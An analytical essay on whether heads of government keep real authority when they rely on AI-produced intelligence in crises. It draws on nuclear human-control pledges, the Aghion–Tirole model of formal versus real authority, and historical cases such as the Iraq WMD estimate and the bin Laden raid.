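# Whether national leaders keep real authority when they depend on AI analysis in crises

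## Leaders, advisers and AI in a crisis

In an international crisis, heads of government have the legal right to decide whether to strike, mobilise, negotiate or wait. They have always relied on other people's accounts of events to make these decisions. Increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) wholly or partly produces some of the assessments, forecasts, summaries and recommendations in those accounts.

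Suppose a president learns that a rival state may be about to launch missiles. According to the national security adviser's one-page assessment, an attack is likely and the president has about an hour to act. Software merged the satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages behind the assessment, a language model wrote the first draft, and the analysts who signed it had half an hour to read it. If the country is the United States and the response under discussion is nuclear, the president alone decides whether to order it. The president can reject the advice, but nobody in the room can redo the analysis, so the president cannot find out within the hour whether rejecting it would be wise.

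A president who depends on AI analysis in a crisis has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. It is less clear that the president also has real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided.

### From collection to decision

Intelligence reaches a leader through a chain of people. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin in the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) journal describes decision-makers as delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can go where they cannot. The chain has roughly six steps. Agencies collect information, analysts work out what it means, and coordinators reconcile the views of different agencies into one assessment. Briefers then present the assessment, advisers and military staff draw up options, and the leader decides. The leader can send questions back down the chain in a slow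 crisis, but may not have time to in a fast one.

AI enters the collection step through early warning. American warning systems already track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two newer projects. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss. This second project is as much analysis as collection, and analysts may struggle to check connections they would have missed themselves.

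Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with nuclear uses "taking a back seat". They also report that it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The CIA has rebuilt its technology and purchasing offices, partly to get more out of the data it holds, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Its director, John Ratcliffe, said of new technology, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as quoted by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, also describes changes at the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence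 Agency. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete without radical change. This is evidence of intent and reorganisation, but the agencies do not publish how much of a given assessment was written by a model rather than an analyst.

The Iran war also produced the case that critics cite most. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats it as an example of people relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. How much of the error came from AI remains unsettled, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). The strike was a targeting decision and not a president's, but it bears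 on presidents because the same kind of analysis also reaches them.

Coordination among intelligence agencies is harder to observe. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations under a Director of National Intelligence who oversees them only loosely. In *Computer says, “war”*, a survey of AI in decisions to use force, Erskine and Miller (2026) say these organisations will probably build their own AI systems for their own purposes. A president might then receive several competing AI assessments, or a blend that reflects what they had in common. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. He is now responsible for both the coordination of intelligence and the president's policy on AI, which is increasingly used to produce that intelligence.

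Most of the public evidence on AI in briefing leaders and preparing their options, the steps closest to the leader, consists of companies' product offerings and outside experts' fears. When Palantir, a data analytics firm, brought Anthropic's Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, it promised to help officials "in their decision-making processes". Scale AI marketed a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's weak points. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, lists decision support among the uses of AI already entering the organisations and systems around nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) raises the prospect of commanders under pressure receiving "algorithm-generated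 menus of response options". Documented cases of a head of government relying directly on such a system are hard to find. Erskine and Miller describe their expectation that AI will increasingly enter these decisions as speculative but well founded.

Most of the available detail is American, which makes the picture lopsided. The Arms Control Association describes the Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do the same thing, in pursuit of what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the Chinese military's goal of "intelligentization", its term for building AI into the armed forces.

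### What the systems can do

Much of the literature on this subject assumes weaker AI systems than leaders' staffs can now use. Erskine and Miller, writing in January 2026, describe language models as machines that produce probable text, cannot deliberate or seek the truth, and only sometimes happen to be right. Whatever its philosophical merits, this description is a poor guide to the work that governments and laboratories now give such systems. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative described governments embedding AI agents, which can plan, adapt and act with little human control, in their core functions. The Arms Control Association cites a July warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research".

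None of this shows that a president can learn a rival leader's intentions from a model. Researchers can run a program or repeat an experiment to see whether it works, but advisers can't check a judgment about intentions this way in a crisis, at least not before the deadline. Still, good results on problems that people can check give advisers a reason to trust the same systems on problems they can't. Better AI therefore removes part of the older worry, that leaders will act on nonsense from a machine, but adds to the worry about control. A government can ignore a bad adviser with little loss, but it may find a very good one indispensable, in the sense that going without it in a crisis would make decisions much slower or much less accurate.

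### Automated response and decision support

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, where a system calculates a response and carries it out on its own. Their examples are underwater or aerial drones whose encounters escalate without anyone intending it, and software that responds to a cyber attack by itself. In such cases a government has in effect delegated the start of a conflict to a machine.

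The other is the decision-support system, software that gives predictions or recommendations to a human decision-maker but does not carry out the action. It may replace some people lower in the chain, but a human still makes the final decision. The question about a leader's authority applies to decision support, because in an automated response no leader is deciding at the moment of action. Regulators also give decision support less attention. Erskine and Miller suggest that this is because software for strategic advice looks harmless compared with a weapon, has obvious civilian uses, and is used in secret meetings that no state wants outsiders to inspect.

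They group the difficulties into four "complications":

1. Machines displace human judgement, and conflicts may escalate by accident, because states deter one another on the assumption that people with human fears and human restraint are deciding on the other side.
2. People who work with these systems tend to accept what the systems produce (automation bias), and may lose the expertise and moral judgement that they would need to do otherwise.
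3. Opaque systems may leave a government unable to explain or defend a decision for war, which weakens its legitimacy at home and abroad and makes it hard to hold anyone to account.
4. The systems change the organisations that adopt them, including their structures, their chains of command and their capacity to decide well.

Researchers who use this framework disagree about how harmful reliance on AI is. In the journal issue that Erskine and Miller introduce, the philosopher Karina Vold argues that decision support could strengthen commanders' reasoning by narrowing and ranking the possible courses of action and by making up for fatigue and emotion. Neil Renic argues in the same issue that reliance on these systems keeps decision-makers from developing the political and moral wisdom needed to decide whether to go to war. Both could be right about different leaders, or about the same leader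 at different times.

### What governments have promised

Governments have responded to the worry about control mainly with the "human in the loop" principle, which requires a human decision before any action. Nearly all of leaders' pledges about their own decisions concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these pledges.

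| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, Britain and the United States, at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | "Human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
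| September 2024 | 61 states, Blueprint for Action of the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Much the same words as the 2022 NPT paper; not binding |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, defence authorisation act | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
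| February 2026 | India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States, report before the 2026 NPT conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| 2026 | Russia, report for the same conference | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |

The Pentagon repeated the 2022 American wording in its updated nuclear planning guidance in 2024.

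These commitments have some value because they rule out a machine that launches on its own, though Erskine and Miller find hardly any support for such a machine anywhere. Most of the commitments specify only who gives the order. Both 2022 texts and the 2024 Blueprint also include the word "informing", which extends the commitment to the work that feeds the decision. This could be read as covering AI analysis, but it requires only that a human take part in that work, and an analyst who forwards a machine's summary meets that requirement. The president in the example above would satisfy every line of the table, because people signed the assessment, a person presented it, and a person gave or withheld the order.

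The word "informing" also appears in some texts but not others. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, and Congress mentioned only its execution. The American report of May 2026 restores "informing" but leaves out "all actions critical to". This may just be loose drafting, but a government that wanted to let software do most of the informing would find little in those three texts to prevent it.

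A leader who orders a conventional strike, a blockade or a mobilisation on the basis of an AI assessment breaks no pledge comparable to those on nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 deals with weapons and the conduct of war, and that limits on AI in the decision to go to war have rarely come up in negotiations. The 2024 REAIM Blueprint goes a little further by mentioning intelligence, command and control, and the risk of miscalculation. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, the United States and China declined to join the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

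The United States and China made slight diplomatic progress on AI in 2026. In early May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that China had raised AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in October 2025 and that no talks had followed. Later that month, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. This agreement to talk does not commit either country to anything about crisis decisions.

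American legislators have drafted the most far-reaching limits. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft would also require military systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets. This requirement comes closer than any of the pledges to regulating the basis for a decision, but it serves commanders and operators who use weapons and does not cover the president's briefing. The prohibition was not yet law by mid-October, when the full House had passed its version of the bill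 but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warned that decision-support systems open new paths to nuclear escalation that the main international initiatives do not adequately address. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) was still calling for agreements that would turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what would count as meaningful human control once decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or once events move so fast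 that they have to. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who remain formally in the loop will end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that they can neither understand nor effectively audit.

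## Formal authority and real authority

A leader who endorses a computer's output without being able to judge it still gives the order. The terms for this situation, formal and real authority, come from economists who studied companies in the 1990s. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) takes most of its examples from business, where shareholders have limited control over a board and executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. Aghion and Tirole also wrote that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

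Formal authority is the right to decide, and a constitution or statute usually settles who has it. Real authority, or effective control, requires that a leader be able to notice when advice is wrong, with the information and time available, and reject it for that reason. Reading the constitution will not show whether a leader can do this.

Influence is weaker than real authority. A foreign minister who persuades a doubtful president to order a blockade has only influence if the president weighed the argument and could have recognized a poor one. The minister has real authority if the president would have approved the proposal whether or not it was sound. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research laboratories, points out that whoever controls which hypotheses and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without any right to approve it. It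 counts human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

Voters and courts usually hold the person with formal authority responsible for a decision, even when someone else made it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a study of commercial AI in management decisions, Park (2026) describes managers as accountable for choices they don't fully control, because the software's vendor has partly fixed the range of options. Some lawyers would prefer liability to follow real authority. Aghion and Tirole report a view, then gaining ground, that courts should hold directors more liable if they oversee fewer activities, presumably because such directors had more chance to know what was happening in each.

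Legitimacy is about whether someone ought to have authority. Legitimacy and real authority can exist separately, as when a junta holds power or an elected president has very little control. To decide whether a president may legitimately defer to a better-informed adviser, the philosopher Joseph Raz would ask whether deferring helps the president act on reasons the president already has.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

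Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to differences in what people know. They take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials may exert substantial control over the state's machinery even though they own none of it.

Their model has a principal (here the leader), an agent (the adviser) and at least three possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. Some would turn out very badly, so nobody would choose one without information. Doing nothing yields zero. The leader's investigation reveals what every project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise reveals nothing. The adviser's investigation works the same way, with probability *e*. An informed adviser then recommends their own favorite project.

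An informed leader chooses the option they prefer and can ignore the adviser's recommendation. A leader who has learned nothing approves the informed adviser's choice, because choosing without information is dangerous and doing nothing brings no benefit. In that case the adviser has real authority and the leader has only formal authority. If neither has learned anything, the leader takes no action.

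The value of the adviser's choice to the leader depends on the fit between their interests, *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest version *a* is the chance that both prefer the same project, and the leader gets nothing from the adviser's favourite when they differ. Let the leader's preferred project be worth 1, and let effort cost the leader *E*²/2. The leader's expected payoff is then

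*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²/2.

The first term covers the cases in which the leader is informed, and the second covers those in which the leader relies on an informed adviser. More effort raises the leader's payoff by 1 − *ea* per unit, because it replaces a payoff of *ea* with a payoff of 1, but the effort itself subtracts *E* per unit. The leader does best where the two amounts are equal, at *E* = 1 − *ea*. The leader should therefore investigate less when the adviser is better or the fit is closer.

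In the full model *e* also changes, because an adviser who expects to be overruled works less hard. Software has no such motive, which is a reason to hold *e* fixed when the adviser is an AI system. The fit *a* also needs a new interpretation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and that it departs from the principal's wishes because nobody can fully specify the principal's aims and because the agent acts on information the principal never sees. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the departure to inherited dispositions and gradual drift rather than rival interests. On either account, *a* can stand for the chance that the system recommends the option a fully informed leader would have chosen.

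### A worked example

Take *a* = 0.9 and compare two advisers. The weaker one is informed half the time and the stronger one 95% of the time.

| | Weaker adviser (*e* = 0.5) | Stronger adviser (*e* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort, and share of decisions the leader settles | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Share the adviser settles | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Share in which neither is informed | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Share in which the leader approves an option the leader would not have chosen | 0.02 | 0.08 |
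| Leader's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With the stronger adviser, the leader settles about one in seven decisions, down from more than half, and approves the wrong option about four times as often. Yet the leader is better off by 0.26. Slightly more than half of that gain is saved effort, and the rest comes from better decisions, mainly because there are far fewer cases in which nobody knows what to do.

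In this model, a leader can therefore gain by giving up real authority, and a rational leader will do so even without laziness, deception or automation bias. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues similarly from the history of Chinese imperial administration that dependence becomes rational when approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the record behind it.

### What the model leaves out

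The leader in the example knows *a*. Suppose instead that the leader believes *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, and chooses effort accordingly. The expected payoff falls to about 0.47 with the weaker adviser and 0.38 with the stronger one. A leader who did all the investigating would get 0.5. The leader would therefore have been better off without either adviser, and the mistake does more harm with the one who seemed better.

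Park's experiments suggest why *a* may be hard to know when the adviser is a commercial AI system. Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, each a choice between an option that favoured a value such as safety, honesty or privacy and a legitimate commercial alternative. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama, one with and one without alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values the vendor has chosen. The unaligned version leaned towards the value-favouring option in 10 dilemmas and the aligned version in 19. Park then added pressure, such as imminent bankruptcy. In the cases where the models had leaned towards the value-favouring option, the unaligned Llama switched sides 67% of the time and the aligned one 9%. OpenAI's commercial model switched 25% of the time and Anthropic's 2%. When Park asked the Llama versions to rank the claims of different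 groups, the unaligned version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and the aligned version in 28%.

Park's study tested small models on short business vignettes, and a leader might reasonably want an adviser that will not change its position on contaminated food. The finding still matters to a government that buys a model, because the government cannot see the priorities the vendor has trained in and may be unable to change them by rewording the question. A government that trains its own models is in a better position, but the study does not cover that case.

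The basic model also leaves out catastrophes. At worst, the adviser's favourite project yields the leader nothing, so the leader can safely approve it without knowing its payoff. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider an option that would do the leader real damage. An uninformed leader can then withhold approval until the adviser has shown that the proposal is not the damaging one. This requires hard information, which the leader can verify instantly and without effort. If the leader can't verify the adviser's assurance, it is only more advice. When one option is a nuclear strike, an average payoff of 0.87 is a poor guide to whether the arrangement is acceptable.

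In the model, inaction also has a known value of zero. But in a crisis, waiting may be the safest course or the most dangerous one, and the leader has to rely on the same analysis to learn which.

Aghion and Tirole do deal with haste, although they have in mind a product that will soon be obsolete and not a missile attack. In this version the leader can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and every delay uses up some of the benefit. If one ignores the discounting of future benefits, the leader should approve at once when

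*a*/(1 − *a*) ≥ *hT*,

where *T* is the time during which acting is worth anything and *h* is the rate at which the leader's own inquiry would produce an answer. Consider the president who has an hour to respond to a warning, and suppose that the value of acting drains away evenly over that hour. With *a* = 0.9, the president should approve the advice immediately unless the staff could expect to settle the question independently in less than about seven minutes. This is sensible for a product launch. It takes no account of a rival making the same calculation, or of an order that nobody can take back.

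### When analysis becomes indispensable

Analysis is indispensable if a government would lose much speed or accuracy without it in a crisis. Frequent use does not make it indispensable, because a president may read a daily summary out of habit and lose little if it stops.

Setting *e* to zero in the model shows how much the leader loses without the adviser. A leader who has planned to work alone gets 0.5, which is 0.10 less than with the weaker adviser and 0.37 less than with the stronger one. If the leader has already cut back on investigating and then loses the adviser suddenly, the payoff drops to 0.40 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, which are losses of 0.20 and 0.73. In general, the sudden loss is (*ae*)², twice the planned loss of (*ae*)²/2. These figures overstate how well a leader does alone, because the simple effort function used here lets that leader learn everything through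 effort that lowers the payoff by 0.5. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty takes too much effort to be worth reaching.

The sudden loss is the one that matters in a crisis, because no government can rebuild a staff of analysts within hours. Park mentions resource dependence, an older idea from the study of organisations, which holds that organisations rely on outside providers when building the same capacity themselves would be slow or expensive. Building advanced AI in-house is likely to be both slow and expensive.

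A leader can keep real authority even when the government cannot do without a source of analysis. A government may need satellite photographs, for example, and still employ people who can tell when someone has misread one. The problem arises when the government also cannot check the analysis. The leader then cannot identify a bad assessment, and can only guard against it by rejecting the whole source, including its good assessments. In the example with the stronger adviser, doing so gives up 0.73 out of 0.87.

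### Hard cases

In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaders lose real authority through ignorance, but someone with formal authority can also be well informed and lack the freedom to act. A constitutional monarch may know that a bill is bad, perhaps better than the ministers do, but convention requires the monarch to sign every bill that parliament passes.

A patient who consents to an operation has real authority over how much risk to accept, but none over whether the surgeon has estimated that risk correctly. The patient can decide whether getting rid of the pain is worth a small risk of death, and the surgeon is no authority on that. But the patient can't judge the surgeon's technique, and probably wouldn't notice if the surgeon had overstated the benefits. A president who decides how much risk of war to run, using probabilities that nobody in the room can check, has the same partial authority.

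Two prime ministers might each approve a hundred assessments in a row. One reads them closely enough to catch a bad one and would have refused it, but all hundred were good. The other could also catch a bad one, but would sign it anyway out of loyalty or fear of blame. Only the first has real authority, because whatever the second's advisers propose goes through. Real authority therefore requires both the ability to reject bad advice and the willingness to do so. Unlike the monarch, the second prime minister could regain control just by deciding to use that ability. Neither has refused an assessment, so anyone trying to measure real authority from the record could not tell them apart by counting refusals.

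Some leaders let minor matters pass and step in on important ones. Aghion and Tirole describe this as voluntarily relinquishing authority and distinguish it from rubber-stamping. The superior in their example could judge the minor proposals too, but holds back so that subordinates will keep showing initiative.

Frequent refusals don't prove that a leader is in control either. Suppose a leader who wants to look independent rejects 30 of every 100 recommendations by drawing lots. If 10 of the 100 are bad, the leader will on average block 3 bad recommendations and 27 good ones. Neither the adviser nor the leader's judgement then determines what happens, so real authority can disappear without passing to anyone.

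*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and organisational rules, even where the machine has no human understanding of its role. Real authority, as defined here, doesn't require such understanding either. If a system's recommendation goes through whether it is good or bad, the system settles the decision.

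### Choosing an adviser and controlling a decision

One could object, with some justification, that a president who chooses to rely on an AI system is exercising authority, much as an owner does by hiring a manager. The leader in the worked example knowingly chooses a low level of effort and benefits from it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher, more important one. By this standard, a president who wants to keep the peace, and does so by picking a system that reliably helps, has kept control at the more important level.

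A president can choose an excellent AI adviser and still lack control over a particular decision, because the president can't tell whether a given assessment is one of the system's rare bad ones. This hardly matters for most government business, since errors average out over many decisions and a president can replace an adviser with a disappointing record. But a crisis may consist of one decision, after which it is too late to choose a better adviser.

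Control over the choice of adviser is also less secure than the objection assumes. To have that control, the president needs a fair idea of how good the system is and how well its priorities match the president's own, and must be able to get rid of it, which isn't possible if the system is indispensable. The choice is also not always the president's, since agencies may have bought the software under a predecessor. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for organisations that hand judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor sets. The principal can change those limits in ordinary delegation, but here the vendor would have to change them.

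So the objection refutes the claim that reliance always means surrendering real authority. A president can keep real authority over which sources to trust and over the general aims of policy, but have none over whether to believe a given warning. If the decision to strike depends on that warning, the president does not have real authority over the strike.

### When an AI adviser needs no formal authority

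Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, asks when an organisation would gain from giving an AI system the formal right to decide, and when the system could have much the same effect by making recommendations. In his model, a strategist with formal authority makes the decision. Without that authority, the strategist makes a recommendation, and the manager in charge follows it with some probability, which Gans calls agreement. Otherwise the manager follows their own judgement. Formal authority adds less the more often managers agree, and adds nothing if they always agree and are as confident in the recommendation as the strategist is.

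Gans then assumes that managers agree with an AI more readily where data are plentiful and results are easy to verify. If so, an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. He compares a decision about supply chains, in which managers follow the AI 85% of the time, with a decision about entering a new market, in which they follow it 40% of the time. In both, formal authority adds value by improving the decision itself and by coordinating it with other decisions. For the supply chain, the improvement is worth 0.22 times the decision's importance, and formal authority captures an extra 15% of the possible gain from coordination. For the new market, the figures are 0.46 and 60%.

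Giving the AI formal authority adds the most value when the amount of data is intermediate, because the AI is then already worth following but managers are not yet convinced. It adds little when data are very scarce, because the AI then has little to contribute.

Gans presents the paper as a thought experiment, and its contrast between data-driven machines and intuitive humans is a premise, not a finding. He concedes that in a sense the contrast "lacks foundation". But the result about agreement doesn't depend on the contrast, because any adviser whom people nearly always follow gains little from a formal right to decide.

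Crises seem more like entering a new market than running a supply chain, because there are few precedents and the rival's intentions are hard to verify. Leaders would therefore probably resist AI advice more in crises than elsewhere. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, likewise predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is most measurable, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. But a crisis decision has measurable parts, such as identifying a launch or estimating when a missile will land. Leaders who have come to agree with a system on those parts may also accept the rest of its assessment, especially if a single document contains both.

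The pledges on nuclear weapons reserve the formal right to decide for humans. In Gans's model, withholding that right from an AI adviser changes few decisions once leaders nearly always follow its advice. The right is still worth keeping because, with nuclear weapons, rejecting one recommendation could matter more than accepting all the earlier ones. But its value depends on whether the leader can tell which recommendation to reject.

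## Whether AI opacity differs from reliance on unverifiable intelligence

Leaders had trouble telling which advice to reject long before AI. Presidents do not meet the agents whose reports they read, and they cannot reproduce a veteran analyst's feel for how a foreign army behaves. Someone who finds the worry about AI overblown could therefore argue:

1. Leaders have never been able to check the intelligence they rely on.
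2. They have had real authority all the same.
3. AI analysis is opaque in the same way as agents, intercepts and analysts' judgement.
4. So leaders can rely on AI analysis and keep real authority.

Opacity means that the user of an assessment cannot follow or check how it was produced. It is one cause of the verification gap, the difference between what advisers tell a leader and what the leader can check in the time available. One argument is that AI leaves this gap about as wide as it always was.

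Leaders' past reliance on intelligence they could not verify does not show that they can keep real authority while relying on opaque AI. Real authority requires being able to reject bad advice because it is bad. If leaders could check none of their intelligence, they never had real authority over decisions that depended on it. If they did have that authority, they must have had some way of checking, and the question is whether it also works for AI.

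### Trusting an expert without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explains how people can rationally believe things they have no evidence for. A layman may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, based on the expert's training and inquiries rather than on the subject itself. Hardwig's main example is a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

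By this standard, a president who believes a competent intelligence service is being rational, but rational belief does not give the president control. Hardwig argues that a layman can raise objections but only the experts can judge whether they are any good, so the layman "cannot rationally refuse to defer". A leader in that position has no real authority over the factual question. However, Hardwig allows that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert is biased, is lying, is covering for colleagues or won't admit a mistake. A leader who knows the advisers well can make such objections without knowing much about missiles.

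Hardwig also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. In an intelligence service this might be the officer who met the agent or the linguist who read the intercept. If an AI system finds a pattern in millions of records that no analyst can follow, nobody has the evidence in this sense. The physicists also depended on instruments that, as Hardwig points out, they were not competent to build or maintain, but other people were, so the chain still ended with someone who understood the equipment. Thorough testing on the same kind of problem could still justify trust in an AI system that nobody understands in this way.

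Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about laymen than Hardwig is. He asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use. These apply to intelligence services and AI systems roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Human intelligence service | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Leaders can hear analysts debate and notice whose objections go unanswered | Staff can have systems debate at any length, but all of them argue fluently |
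| Agreement from other experts | Agencies have partly separate staff and sources | Models from different companies share much of their training data |
| Appraisals by third parties | Inspectors, allied services and legislative committees | Outside evaluators, who mostly test tasks unlike a crisis |
| Interests and biases | Careers, agency budgets, attachment to a policy | The vendor's interests, and dispositions acquired in training |
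| Track record | Long, patchy and mostly secret | Large on everyday tasks, short for each new version, almost empty for crises |

Goldman treats debate as useful but risky evidence. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, a novice has some reason to trust the first, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. Quick and smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them, and so can a language model, whether or not its assessment is right.

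### Agreement and the Iraq estimate

A leader who can't judge an assessment may take comfort when several sources agree. Goldman shows when this is a mistake. Suppose adviser X reports that an attack is coming. Agreement from adviser Y adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong:

P(Y agrees | X reports an attack, and it is coming) > P(Y agrees | X reports an attack, and it is not).

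If the two probabilities are equal, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and Y's agreement is worth nothing.

Suppose a leader initially thinks an attack is 10% likely and has two advisers, X and Y. Each would report an attack 80% of the time if one were coming and 20% of the time if not. If X reports an attack, the leader's estimate rises to 31%. If Y has worked independently and agrees, it rises to 64%. If Y simply repeats X, it stays at 31%. If Y would back up a correct report from X 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, Y's agreement raises it only to 40%. A leader who mistakes this last case for the independent one will think an attack is 64% likely when the reports support an estimate of only 40%.

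Something like this happened before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The estimate relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed "Curveball", for its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that Curveball had made the story up. German intelligence had kept the Americans from questioning him directly, and American defence intelligence had circulated nearly 100 reports from him. Another source seemed to confirm the story, and the estimate included his account even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about his fabrications five months earlier.

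Human agencies can also agree for bad reasons, which supports the argument from continuity. Goldman thinks experts in the same field very commonly influence each other or follow the same third party. However, the Iraq case gives less support to the claim that leaders kept real authority. President Bush had no practical way to discover that the reporting on the mobile laboratories was bad. He had more basis for doubting the claims about nuclear weapons, because the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the estimate itself. But a senior White House official said in 2003 that Bush had not read the whole estimate, which was about 90 pages long.

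Agreement between AI models may be even weaker evidence than agreement between intelligence agencies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a government that buys several systems to check each other. It could reduce the problem by deliberately giving the systems different intelligence to work from, or by having some analysts reach a view without AI.

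After the Iraq failure, investigators could also find out who had met Curveball, who had doubted him and where those doubts had stopped being passed on. In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements on Iraq did not reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes how this led the government to create a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose standards require, among other things, that analysis be auditable. An agency that can't reconstruct how a model weighed its sources would find it harder to learn from a failure in this way.

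### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him widely differing estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to accounts collected in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014), the head of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people in a key meeting were at about 80%, and some were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50/50.

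Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have made better use of the estimates that bin Laden was in the compound. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seemed equally credible, he should have averaged them, which gives 69%. The lowest estimate probably deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" told to doubt the evidence. Bin Laden's presence there doesn't settle who was right, since a single success is compatible with any of these figures.

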